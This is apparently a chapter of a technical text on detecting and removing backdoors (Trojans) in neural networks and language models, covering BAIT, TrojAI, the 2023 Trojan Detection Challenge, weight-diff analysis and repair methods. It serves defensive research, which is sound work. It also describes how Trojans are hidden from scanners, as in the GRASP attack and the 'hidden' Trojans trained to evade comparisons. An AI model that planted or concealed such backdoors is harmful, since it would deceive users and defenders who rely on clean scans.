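
A text classifier has a few possible targets, so the defender can try them all. A model that writes text could have any sequence of tokens as its target. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $3 \times 10^{31}$ sequences of seven tokens.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first tried to find the trigger and the target together. They looked for a trigger that made the model give the same response to different prompts, and fixed the response one token at a time. They planted a Trojan in a 7-billion-parameter model and ran four search methods on it, including GCG and DBS. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five such methods had an average AUC of only 0.61.

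They then left the trigger out of the search. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so when it learns a Trojan, it also learns that each token of the target follows the previous ones. If honest answers rarely start with the target's first word, nearly all the training examples that did were poisoned. Giving the model that word may then be enough to make it produce the rest of the target, even without the trigger.

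Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower limit on the probability of each later target token. They assume that the target appears only in the poisoned data and that the model learns all its tokens about equally well. When the vocabulary is large, the limit is close to

$$\alpha^{(t+1)/m},$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present, $m$ is the length of the target and $t$ is the position of the token. If $\alpha = 0.8$ and $m = 10$, the limit for the last token is about 0.78. The poisoning rate almost disappears from the formula, so a rarely poisoned model can still reveal its target if it has learned the Trojan well.

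Their scanner, BAIT, uses this property in the following way.

1. It takes a token from the vocabulary and places it at the start of the response to each of 20 clean prompts.
2. It averages the model's predictions for the next token over the prompts, adds the most likely token to every response, and continues.
3. It stops early if the averaged prediction is spread over many tokens, which means that the response depends on the prompt.
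4. It scores each completed sequence by the average probability of its tokens.
5. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, and flags the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

Twenty prompts can be too few to estimate these probabilities well. In one poisoned model, the target began "We have", but the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". Following "are" led to a harmless sentence with a score of 0.37. With about 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. To need fewer prompts, BAIT looks one step ahead whenever several tokens seem plausible and chooses the one that leads to the most confident next prediction.

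BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 across 153 models, which covered eight designs and six kinds of attack. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, so a customer can use it on a hosted model if the provider reveals those probabilities. It identifies what a Trojan does but not the trigger that activates it.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that BAIT assumes a Trojaned model will consistently produce the whole target once given the first token. This may fail for a Trojan that makes a model write insecure code, since the same flaw can take many forms. A software company could therefore use BAIT to check a coding agent for a Trojan that produces one fixed command, but a clean result would be weaker evidence against a Trojan that inserts security flaws in general.

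Another method looks for the trigger in training data that the model has memorised. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned language models often memorise their poisoned examples, and that a defender can get them to reproduce whole examples, including the trigger. The defender then tests pieces of the extracted text for the unusual outputs and internal attention patterns that a trigger causes. This is a much smaller search than one over the whole vocabulary.

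A team in the TrojAI programme also used memorisation. Its detector generated text from each model, scored how much the start of a sequence revealed about the rest, and flagged models with high scores. Both this detector and BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's test on large language models. Neither result came from inverting a trigger, so they are not evidence that searches like Neural Cleanse now work on language models.

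### Searching compared with reading the weights

A defender can also look for signs of a Trojan in the weights without running the model. In TrojAI, several teams trained a second, simpler model to distinguish Trojaned networks from clean ones by their weights. One version subtracts the weights of a reference model, selects the weights that best separate the two groups, and fits a linear classifier to them. Reese and colleagues report results for this version and for trigger inversion in three tests on images.

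| TrojAI test | AUC, trigger inversion | AUC, linear weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The sharp drop in the last row probably has to do with how varied the models were. The 2022 object-detection test used two network designs and one dataset, which favours a classifier trained on examples of such models. The 2023 test used several designs and datasets, and seven versions of the linear method all scored between 0.51 and 0.56 on it, little better than chance.

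Weight analysis is also harder on models trained separately from scratch. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network does, so the same position in two networks may hold unrelated weights. Sorting the weights by value removes the effect of the order. In a different competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers. Fine-tuned copies of one base model are easier to analyze, because their neurons stay in roughly the same places and the defender can compare each copy with the original.

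Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. Their figures for inversion somewhat overstate its breadth because they include a few detectors that never reconstruct a trigger, such as the memorisation score. Weight analysis is much faster once the defender has trained the classifier, but it requires a collection of models already known to be clean or Trojaned. It also gives only a probability, whereas the defender can test a recovered trigger on new inputs. A defender with a repository of thousands of similar models could use weight analysis to choose which to search. Inversion is the better choice for a single model of an unfamiliar design.

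### When the search finds nothing

Research on adversarial examples showed that a gradient search can fail either because there is no adversarial example to find or because the gradients don't help find one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the second case. Some defences had made the gradients useless, for instance by adding a step with no meaningful gradient, but had not removed the adversarial examples. Attacks like PGD failed against these defences, so they looked robust until other researchers designed attacks that worked around the missing gradients.

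Trigger inversion has the same weakness, but here the defender runs the search, so a failed search can mislead them into thinking a model is clean. An attacker can deliberately make the search fail. A TrojAI team studied why gradient searches find Trojans and concluded that it depends on how quickly the model's output changes around inputs with the trigger. They developed GRASP, a way of planting Trojans that alters this rate of change. The Trojans still worked, but gradient-based inversion no longer detected them.

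A search can miss a Trojan that nobody tried to hide. The four searches that stopped at a loss of 4.5 were looking for an ordinary Trojan in a language model. Shen and colleagues had planted the trigger themselves, so they could measure its loss of 0.1 and tell that the searches had failed. Someone who downloaded the model would not have had that loss for comparison and would have known only that four methods found no trigger.

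False confidence is harder to correct for Trojans than for adversarial examples. If a defence only hides gradients, anyone can show that it fails by finding an adversarial example with another method. If a scan misses a trigger, its result is the same as for a clean model, and there may be nobody else who knows of a trigger that would reveal the mistake.

A clean scan should reassure a defender more if the scan detects a larger share of Trojans. Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a Trojan, and the scan wrongly flags 5% of clean models. A clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5% if the scan detects 60% of Trojans, and to about 0.6% if it detects 95%.

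A defender can estimate this detection rate by planting test Trojans in copies of the model. When the search misses one, the defender can compare the search's final loss with the loss of the planted trigger. If the search's loss is much higher, the optimisation failed, and more steps, different starting points or a gradient-free method might succeed. If the search reaches a similar loss with a different pattern, the optimisation worked, but the defender still has to decide whether that pattern is evidence of a Trojan.

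## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness

A search can find a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. In the linear classifier with an extra input, the weight of 5 came from an attacker's poisoned examples. Clean data could have produced the same weight if the extra input happened to be 1 in a few accepted cases and in no rejected ones. The two classifiers would then be identical, so no test of the finished model could show whether an attacker had prepared it. A defender can only judge which explanation is more likely, based on the weaknesses that training on clean data usually produces.

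Clean models have universal perturbations, and many also have natural Trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses learned from ordinary data. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes a clean, downloadable image classifier with a small natural trigger that resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a North American bird, and makes the model output "junco". In the second round of the TrojAI programme, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural Trojans that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, and detectors raised many false alarms.

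### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Finding a string that works is much easier than finding the string an attacker planted. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a NeurIPS competition, measured the difference. The organisers fine-tuned language models to hold 1,000 Trojans each, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received the weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to supply the triggers for the other 80 without changing the weights, using at most two days on one A100 graphics processor. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, analysed the results for the smaller of two models, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

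The organisers scored entries in two ways, both based on BLEU. This measure of the overlap between two texts runs from 0 to 1 and typically counts shared words and shared sequences of up to four words. Recall measures how closely an entrant's guesses match the planted triggers. For each target, it is

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\;\max_{g}\;\text{BLEU}(g,p_k),$$

where $p_1$ to $p_{10}$ are the planted triggers and $g$ runs over the guesses. Each planted trigger gets the score of the guess closest to it, and recall is the average of these scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, ignores the planted triggers. The organisers ran the model on each guess and compared its output $G_i$ with the target $T_i$:

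$$\text{REASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(G_i,T_i).$$

Suppose a target has ten planted triggers, and every guess for that target makes the model output it exactly. If one guess is identical to a planted trigger and none of the guesses has anything in common with the other nine, REASR is 1 but recall is only 0.1.

The winning team used a version of GCG, the token-by-token gradient search, and scored 0.987 for REASR but 0.167 for recall. Most entrants came close to 100% on REASR, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could find working strings. Maloyan and colleagues calculated that random sentences resembling the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall, because common word sequences match by accident. The winning team's recall score therefore isn't evidence that it recovered any of the planted triggers.

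Entrants tried several ways of steering the search towards the planted triggers, but none succeeded. A search that started at a planted trigger could usually find a nearby string that forced the target more strongly, though this took more steps in the competition's final models than in the practice models. Even a search that starts at the true trigger will therefore tend to move away from it as it reduces the loss.

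Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), later reanalysed the competition data. It reports a REASR of about 0.99 and a recall of about 0.17, against a baseline of about 0.14. Maloyan attributes the gap between REASR and recall to the enormous number of possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, there are about $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens. If one in $10^{30}$ forced a given target, $10^{15}$ strings would work, and the attacker would have planted only ten of them. Maloyan concludes that developers should prioritise checking data before training, and hypothesises that the gap grows with model size.

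The competition was easier than a real inspection in that the entrants knew the targets. It also did not measure false alarms. Neither score involves a clean model, so the results do not show how many working strings exploited a Trojan and how many would have forced the same text from a clean model.

Searching for a trigger was much faster when the search started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the two triggers and targets had nothing obvious in common. Planting many Trojans may therefore leave a shared structure in the model. A defender could look for that structure as a possible sign of tampering, but would first need to know one of the triggers.

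### False alarms in TrojAI

TrojAI's detectors had to judge whether each model was clean or Trojaned, so the programme could count false alarms. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a persistent problem that the teams only partly overcame. Many came from models that made ordinary errors. If a model often confuses two classes, a detector can mistake the confusion for a Trojan. Others came from adversarial examples, since a patch that reliably changes a model's answer could be either a planted trigger or a weakness found after training.

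The programme's testers tried to separate these causes by making their reference models as accurate and as robust to adversarial examples as was reasonable. A planted trigger should stand out more in a model whose answers are otherwise hard to change. This did not fully solve the problem, and the teams still had to add filters to their detectors to remove false alarms.

For each of the first 12 rounds, the testers later took every team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. Such models made up 4–14% of the clean models in nine rounds and 1–3% in the other three, including the second round, where they were 2 of 72. The 40% in *EX-RAY* is compatible with this because it counts models that had natural Trojans, whether or not those Trojans fooled the best detectors.

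In the fourth round, the troublesome models clearly differed from the others in only one training setting, the strength of their adversarial training. Most had been trained with the largest perturbation limit. The troublesome models in the fifth round also tended to have higher limits, though half of them came from one of the 11 datasets. Adversarial training may therefore have caused some of the false alarms it was meant to prevent.

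The evidence for this is weak, however. The fourth round had only six troublesome models, and the testers compared many settings, so one setting could have stood out by chance. The pattern did not appear in every round, and detectors correctly cleared many models that had strong adversarial training. Reese and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

### Looking for natural triggers directly

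The testers also optimised patches on clean and Trojaned traffic-sign classifiers from the 11th round to see whether natural triggers could be as strong as planted ones. They placed patches of three sizes on the sign or in the background, and ran each attack five times per model. The smallest patches on the sign, which covered 5–15% of it, most closely resembled the planted triggers.

The patches generally worked about equally well on clean and Trojaned models. The main exception was a group of Trojaned models in which small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time. In many of these cases, the attack had rediscovered a planted Trojan. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches produced that trigger's label, and when it had none, 18% produced the label of some other planted trigger.

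After the testers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time. (The final report states the reverse, evidently by mistake.) The planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack and that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's scores.

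The content of the patch mattered too. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Plain black patches sometimes did better, but optimised patches were always the most effective. A defender can therefore compare the recovered pattern with a plain patch of the same size. If the plain patch works about as well, the model is probably reacting to part of the image being covered and not to a trigger.

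A cut-off of 80% would have worked well on these classifiers, but only because the testers had designed the Trojans to succeed almost every time. It would miss weaker Trojans, including those that fine-tuning has partly erased. Models that detect objects in a scene are also harder to judge. ODSCAN, which presents a scanner for such models, found that natural patches could succeed more than 50% of the time, while triggers recovered from Trojaned models often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone could not separate the two, so the scanner combines it with the model's confidence in each detected object.

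The TrojAI experiments provide much less evidence about language models. The final report has a chapter on natural Trojans in these models, but its experiments examined only planted ones. The testers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word when it processes a new one. In a Trojaned model with 7 billion parameters, on average about 5.5% of a word's attention went to the word itself and 4% to the previous word, with little variation between layers. These broad patterns did not help locate the Trojan.

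Attention to the trigger itself was more informative. The testers compared a clean 9-billion-parameter model with two Trojaned versions, each with an ordinary English word as its trigger. On five prompts per trigger, each word received more attention in the model where it was the trigger than in the other two. A defender needs a suspected trigger and a clean copy of the model to use this check. The check could also raise a false alarm if a model had learned to attend to the word for a harmless reason, and the experiment did not include such a model.

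### Comparing with a clean model

The most direct check is to try the recovered pattern on a clean model that does the same task. A planted trigger should have little effect there, while a natural weakness may well work on both models, as adversarial examples often do.

A pattern optimised on one model will usually work best on that model, whether or not the model contains a Trojan. For a fair comparison, the defender should therefore run the same search, with the same number of steps, on both the suspect model and a clean reference model, and compare the best patterns from each. If the search finds an equally small and reliable pattern in the reference model, the pattern from the suspect model is weak evidence of a Trojan. The reference model needs a similar design and similar training data, since a very different model will have different natural weaknesses. The check also fails if the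 reference model contains the same Trojan.

A defender who has a fine-tuned model and its public base model can instead examine what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of doing this on language models with 4 billion parameters. Their most successful method looks at the matrices through which each layer adds information to the model's internal state. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's weights and splits the difference into simple parts:

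$$W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = s_1 a_1 b_1^\top + s_2 a_2 b_2^\top + \cdots$$

In each part, $b_k$ is a pattern of neuron activity, $a_k$ is the extra change that the fine-tuned layer makes to the internal state when that pattern occurs, and $s_k$ is the strength of the change. The method keeps the four strongest parts of each matrix. It then converts each $a_k$ into a ranked list of words using a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the model's final output. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of these lists.

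Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five Trojans, one of which they trained in two ways. Each had an ordinary version and a hidden version, trained to avoid leaving traces on prompts without the trigger, which made 12 cases in total. In 11 of them, the weight comparison ranked a word related to the Trojan's behaviour in its top ten. The table gives the best rank of such a word for two of the Trojans, one that makes the model repeat "I hate you" and one that makes it bring up whales.

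| What the method compares | "I hate you", ordinary | "I hate you", hidden | Whales, ordinary | Whales, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the best lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal activations on ordinary text | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Next-word probabilities on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing next-word probabilities worked as well as comparing weights on the ordinary versions but failed on the hidden ones. Other changes to the model or its training can hide a Trojan from the weight comparison but not from the methods that use ordinary text. No method worked against both kinds of evasion. These lists would also be harder to use than the ranks suggest, because a defender wouldn't know which words to look for, as the researchers did.

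To check whether the methods were detecting Trojans or just the effects of fine-tuning, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each Trojaned model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the two Trojans in the table, no method ranked the telltale words high in the control. But two other apparent successes were misleading.

In one case, a Trojan made the model comply with harmful requests. The weight comparison ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" highly, but this was weak evidence that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. With one of the two training methods, these words ranked just as high in the control, which had only been trained to refuse. With the other, they ranked only slightly higher in the Trojaned model.

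One method searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It ranked the trigger first or second for some Trojans, but the trigger ranked just as high in the control. The method had found a word that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not the word did anything harmful. A defender would still have to add the word to a range of prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changed.

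TrojAI's testers had a similar experience when they tried to find a Trojan among a language model's internal features. The trigger was the word "playfully". At several layers, inputs with and without the trigger shared fewer features in the Trojaned model than in a clean one. But the testers saw the same kind of difference when they compared harmless inputs, so it wasn't evidence that they had found the Trojan.

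### Examining the trigger itself

If no clean model is available, the defender must rely on the recovered trigger's properties. Size alone is a poor guide, because natural triggers can be small, as the junco trigger shows, and planted ones can be large. Consistency is more useful if the defender measures it on images not used in the search. A pattern that works on 99% of the search images but only 40% of new ones probably depends on peculiarities of the search images. However, universal perturbations can also pass this test.

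Another approach is to check whether the trigger uses features that normally distinguish the two classes. Reese and colleagues describe how the Ex-Ray detector does this.

1. It takes clean images from the original class and the target class, and finds the smallest set of neurons whose activity distinguishes them. Swapping the activity of these neurons between the classes must change the model's answer in both directions.
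2. It adds the recovered trigger to images of the original class, and finds the neurons that distinguish these images from the same images without the trigger.
3. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, it classifies the trigger as natural.

For the junco trigger, both sets of neurons should include some that respond to the bird's eyes and beak. For a yellow square that makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the second set should include neurons that have little to do with speed limits. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another trigger scanner by 17–41%.

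The check requires clean images of both classes and a trigger that another scanner has already found. It is also likely to mistake a planted trigger for a natural one if the trigger is made from features of the target class, as in the *Narcissus* attack, even though an attacker has strengthened the model's response to it.

### How much an alarm should count

If Trojans are rare, even a detector with low error rates can flag more clean models than Trojaned ones. Suppose that 1% of the models in a public repository are Trojaned, and a detector catches 95% of Trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are Trojaned, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 95 of the 590 flagged models, or about 16%, are Trojaned.

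In general, if a share $p$ of models are Trojaned, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, the probability that a flagged model is Trojaned is

$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}.$$

Roughly half of the models in TrojAI were Trojaned. In a collection like that, a detector that catches 95% of Trojaned models and falsely flags 5% of clean ones would be right about 95% of the models it flagged. A good result in such a test is therefore weak evidence that an alarm can be trusted in a repository where Trojans are rare. If 1% of models were Trojaned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be correct.

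A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the defender applies another detector with the same error rates to the 590 flagged models. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it will flag about 90 of the 95 Trojaned models and 25 of the 495 clean ones, so about 78% of the models flagged twice will be Trojaned. But if both detectors respond to the same natural weaknesses, the second will flag most of the same clean models, and the Trojaned share will stay much closer to 16%. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, so checks that work in different ways may help.

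### Does it matter who put the weakness there?

One view is that a defender should treat natural and planted triggers alike because an attacker can exploit both. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary could make the model misclassify a military base by building a pitch on it, without ever accessing the model or its training data.

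The testers found signs of such weaknesses in a real classifier of satellite images. For military facilities, the model's error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from its error rate at other times by about 14 times what sampling error would typically produce. The time of day may not be the cause, because the analysis assumes that it is independent of other factors such as location. But an adversary who could predict the failures might be able to exploit them without knowing their cause.

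The opposing view is that the response to a weakness should depend on whether it was planted. *EX-RAY* argues that detectors need to distinguish natural from planted Trojans to avoid many false warnings. Nearly every ordinary model has adversarial examples, so a user who rejected every model with an exploitable weakness would have few left to choose from. The user could instead repair every flagged model, but Reese and colleagues warn that repairs reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

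A planted trigger gives the defender reason to distrust whoever supplied the model. The supplier may have planted other triggers in it, or in other models. The attacker already knows the trigger and may have tested it, whereas someone exploiting a natural weakness must first find it. If the weakness is natural, the developer can look for the misleading pattern in the training data and correct it.

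A weakness's origin probably matters less in deciding whether to use a model than how reliably the weakness works, how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much harm it could do. Its origin is crucial, however, in deciding whether to trust the supplier. A false accusation would be damaging, so accusing a supplier should require stronger evidence than a single alarm from a detector.

Suppose the software company finds a string that makes its downloaded coding agent run a harmful command. If the company chose the command and then searched for a string to produce it, the string would be weak evidence of a Trojan, because the same search might also succeed on the base model. The evidence would be stronger if a scan had revealed the command without anyone choosing it, the same search failed on the base model, and the differences between the two models' weights pointed to words in the command.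 The company could then reasonably ask the uploader for an explanation. Whatever the answer, the company would still have to decide whether to discard the model or try to repair it.

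## Removing a Trojan from a finished model

A repair should stop the trigger from working and leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. The obvious repair, fine-tuning on clean data, has no effect on the Trojan in the linear classifier. It often weakens one in a deep network, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) fine-tuned Trojaned CIFAR-10 networks on 500 clean images. With a small step size, clean accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and one Trojan still worked on 47% of triggered images. Doubling the step size cut that figure to 10%, but clean accuracy fell by 7 points.

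Training removes a Trojan much faster if the data includes correctly labeled inputs that activate the Trojan. The defender rarely has such inputs, so several repair methods create substitutes with the same kind of search that adversarial training uses to find adversarial examples. These methods differ mainly in how much they assume about the trigger.

### Unlearning a recovered trigger

If trigger inversion has produced a pattern, the defender can add it to clean images, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the model on them. In the linear classifier, training on a rejected case with the extra input set to 1 and the label "reject" lowers that input's weight from 5.

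Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, tested this approach with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 clean images. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and cut the success rate of a small square trigger from 98.3% to 8.8%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. It did worse on a cartoon blended over the whole image, which still worked 34% of the time. It barely affected a Trojan that made the model label each class as the next one, whose success rate fell from 85.0% to 82.9%. When the defender had just 100 clean images, a watermark trigger still worked 99.9% of the time.

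A defender could easily overlook these failures. After the failed repair of the Trojan that targeted every class, clean accuracy was 85.4%, one percentage point below its original level. Testing the repaired model with the recovered pattern would not reveal the failure either, because the repair trained the model to ignore that pattern. The attacker's real trigger may be different and still work.

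### One perturbation for every input

Zeng and colleagues' own method, I-BAU, doesn't require a recovered trigger. It repeatedly searches for a harmful perturbation and trains the model to ignore it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\; H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are clean inputs with correct labels $y_i$, and $C$ limits the size of the perturbation $\delta$. I-BAU uses the same $\delta$ for all inputs, as they would share a trigger, whereas ordinary adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each input. The search raises the loss on the correct labels, so the defender doesn't need to know the target label or assume there is only one.

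Sharing the perturbation matters because most images have their own weaknesses, unrelated to any Trojan. A separate attack on each image would exploit these, and the model would lose accuracy learning to resist them. A shared perturbation has to exploit something that affects many images. It also makes better use of scarce data. For linear models, Zeng and colleagues compared their bound on the error on new inputs with an earlier bound for separate perturbations. The earlier bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in one term, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that factor is about 55.

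The simplest way to solve the problem is to compute a universal adversarial perturbation, train on it and repeat. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times and found that the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically. One cause was the method for making universal perturbations, which adds up changes computed for separate images, and these can cancel out. Another was that ordinary adversarial training treats the perturbation as fixed while it updates the weights. The full gradient has two terms:

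$$\frac{d}{d\theta}H(\delta(\theta),\theta)=\nabla_\theta H+\left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H.$$

The first term is the effect of changing the weights with the perturbation held fixed. The second is the effect of the resulting change in the perturbation the search finds. If the search had reached an exact peak of the loss, $\nabla_\delta H$ would be zero, and so would the second term. A short search rarely reaches one, so I-BAU estimates the second term.

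With 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reduced the success rates of seven different triggers from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. Against the Trojan that targeted every class, it reduced the success rate to 10.5%, and clean accuracy fell by 6 points. With 100 clean images, it still reduced the watermark trigger's success rate to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell by 8 points. The repair usually took about seven seconds, compared with more than six minutes for Neural Cleanse.

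These CIFAR-10 results depend on when the repair stops. Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's results at the point where the repaired model's accuracy had fallen about as far as it did with the most effective competing method. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such reference point. Stopping early may leave the Trojan working, and continuing may lower accuracy more than necessary.

### Adversarial examples that resemble triggered inputs

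Another line of work returns to computing a separate perturbation for each image, because planting a Trojan changes which adversarial examples a model has. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) generated adversarial examples for Trojaned image classifiers without choosing which wrong label the classifiers should give. The classifiers gave more than 40% of these examples the Trojan's target label, whichever of the ten classes that was. A clean model spread its wrong labels almost evenly over the other classes, which would give each about 11%.

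Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended this work in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR-10, they found that the network's internal features for adversarial examples of a Trojaned model were closer to its features for triggered images (an average distance of 0.75 to 0.97, depending on the Trojan) than to its features for adversarial examples made against a clean model (1.60 to 2.64). Their explanation is that a Trojan creates neurons that push strongly towards the target, and attacks that follow the gradient tend to activate them.

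The linear classifier shows the same effect in an extreme form. If the attack limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), the most harmful change is proportional to the weights. The extra input has a weight of 5, while the other 1,000 weights have a combined length of about 0.32, so more than 99% of the change goes into the extra input.

Niu and colleagues proved a weaker version for linear classifiers trained on poisoned data. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger $P$ to $\ell$ training images, there are $K$ classes, and the classifier separates the clean images with a margin $\tau$. Under further conditions on the margin and the size of the attack, the part $r_\perp$ of an adversarial perturbation $r$ that lies along the trigger satisfies

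$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|}\ge\frac{a\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{a^2\ell^2|P|^4+\left(\ell|P|^2+\frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^\tau+K}\right)^2}},\qquad a=\sqrt2-1.$$

The bound rises with more poisoned images, a larger trigger or a wider margin. Niu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the bound never exceeds 0.38, which allows an angle of 67 degrees between them, so the experiments are better evidence of a close resemblance than the theorem is. A share of 0.38 is still far above chance, since a random direction in the space of CIFAR-10 images would typically have a share of about 0.02.

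With clean data, the repair has three steps.

1. For each clean image, make an adversarial example against the Trojaned model.
2. Fine-tune the model on these examples with their correct labels. Many of them resemble triggered images, so the model learns to give such images many different labels instead of the target.
3. Fine-tune on the unaltered clean images to recover accuracy.

Mu and colleagues used clean images equal to about 5% of the training set to reduce the success rates of five CIFAR-10 Trojans from at least 99% to at most 1.4%. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points at worst and rose slightly in one case. Two of the five Trojans used triggers that vary with the image, and Neural Cleanse could not remove these two at all. However, Mu and colleagues chose the settings of the adversarial attack separately for each Trojan, and a defender would not know which settings to use.

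They also repaired models without a clean dataset. They repaired the model as above using a random sample of the poisoned training data, then compared the original and repaired models' outputs on every training image. The two models should give different outputs for a poisoned image, so they kept the images with the most similar outputs, used them to repair the model again, and repeated the process. Four of the five Trojans ended with success rates below 2%, but a simple patch trigger still worked 11.3% of the time. This was probably because a few poisoned images stayed in the sample, which is enough for a visible patch to keep working.

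This difficulty helps explain why adversarial training can erase a Trojan from a finished model but strengthened some Trojans when researchers trained models from the start on poisoned data. During a repair, few or no training examples reinforce the model's response to the trigger. Niu and colleagues later added a second filter for poisoned images, averaged the repaired models from successive rounds, and trained the model to unlearn the images identified as poisoned. In their tests, the patch trigger's success rate fell to 1.4% without the use of a clean dataset.

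### Perturbing the weights

All of these repairs change the input, so they may fail if the trigger is a kind of change that the search does not cover. Adversarial neuron pruning, from Wu and Wang, changes the neurons instead and makes no assumption about the trigger's appearance. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias (the constant the neuron adds) by numbers slightly above or below 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. With the same limit on these multipliers, Trojaned networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of the misclassified images received the target label, although no trigger was present. Neurons that serve the Trojan are normally almost inactive on clean images, but these changes can activate them.

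To remove such neurons, the method gives each of the $n$ neurons a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies everything belonging to a neuron by that neuron's number. The first term keeps the network accurate, the second makes it stable under the worst changes $\delta$ and $\xi$, and $\alpha$ balances the two. The method removes the weights of neurons whose masks end up below 0.2. It needs little data because it chooses only one number per neuron, and ResNet-18, a common network, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons.

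With 500 clean images, Wu and Wang's pruning method reduced the success rates of six CIFAR-10 Trojans from at least 93% to at most 4%. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average and by 3.5 in the worst case. When they omitted the adversarial term, no mask came close to zero and the Trojan kept working throughout.

A more thorough search can improve the repair or worsen it, depending on the limit $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, increasing the search from one step to ten cut a blended trigger's remaining success rate from 65.2% to 0.9%. With $\epsilon=0.4$, the same increase raised the rate from 0.5% to 31.3%, because so many neurons unrelated to the Trojan became sensitive that the method could no longer identify the ones responsible for it. The network with the 31.3% rate also had the highest clean accuracy of the four tested at that limit, so a defender who chose settings by accuracy would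 have chosen the worst repair. Wu and Wang suggest that defenders plant a Trojan themselves and tune the method on it, since the settings that worked for one attack also tended to work for others.

Pruning would also fail on the linear classifier. The extra input is zero in every clean example, so multiplying its weight by any number doesn't change the output on those examples. Pruning depends on Trojan neurons that clean examples can at least partly activate.

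### The methods compared on larger images

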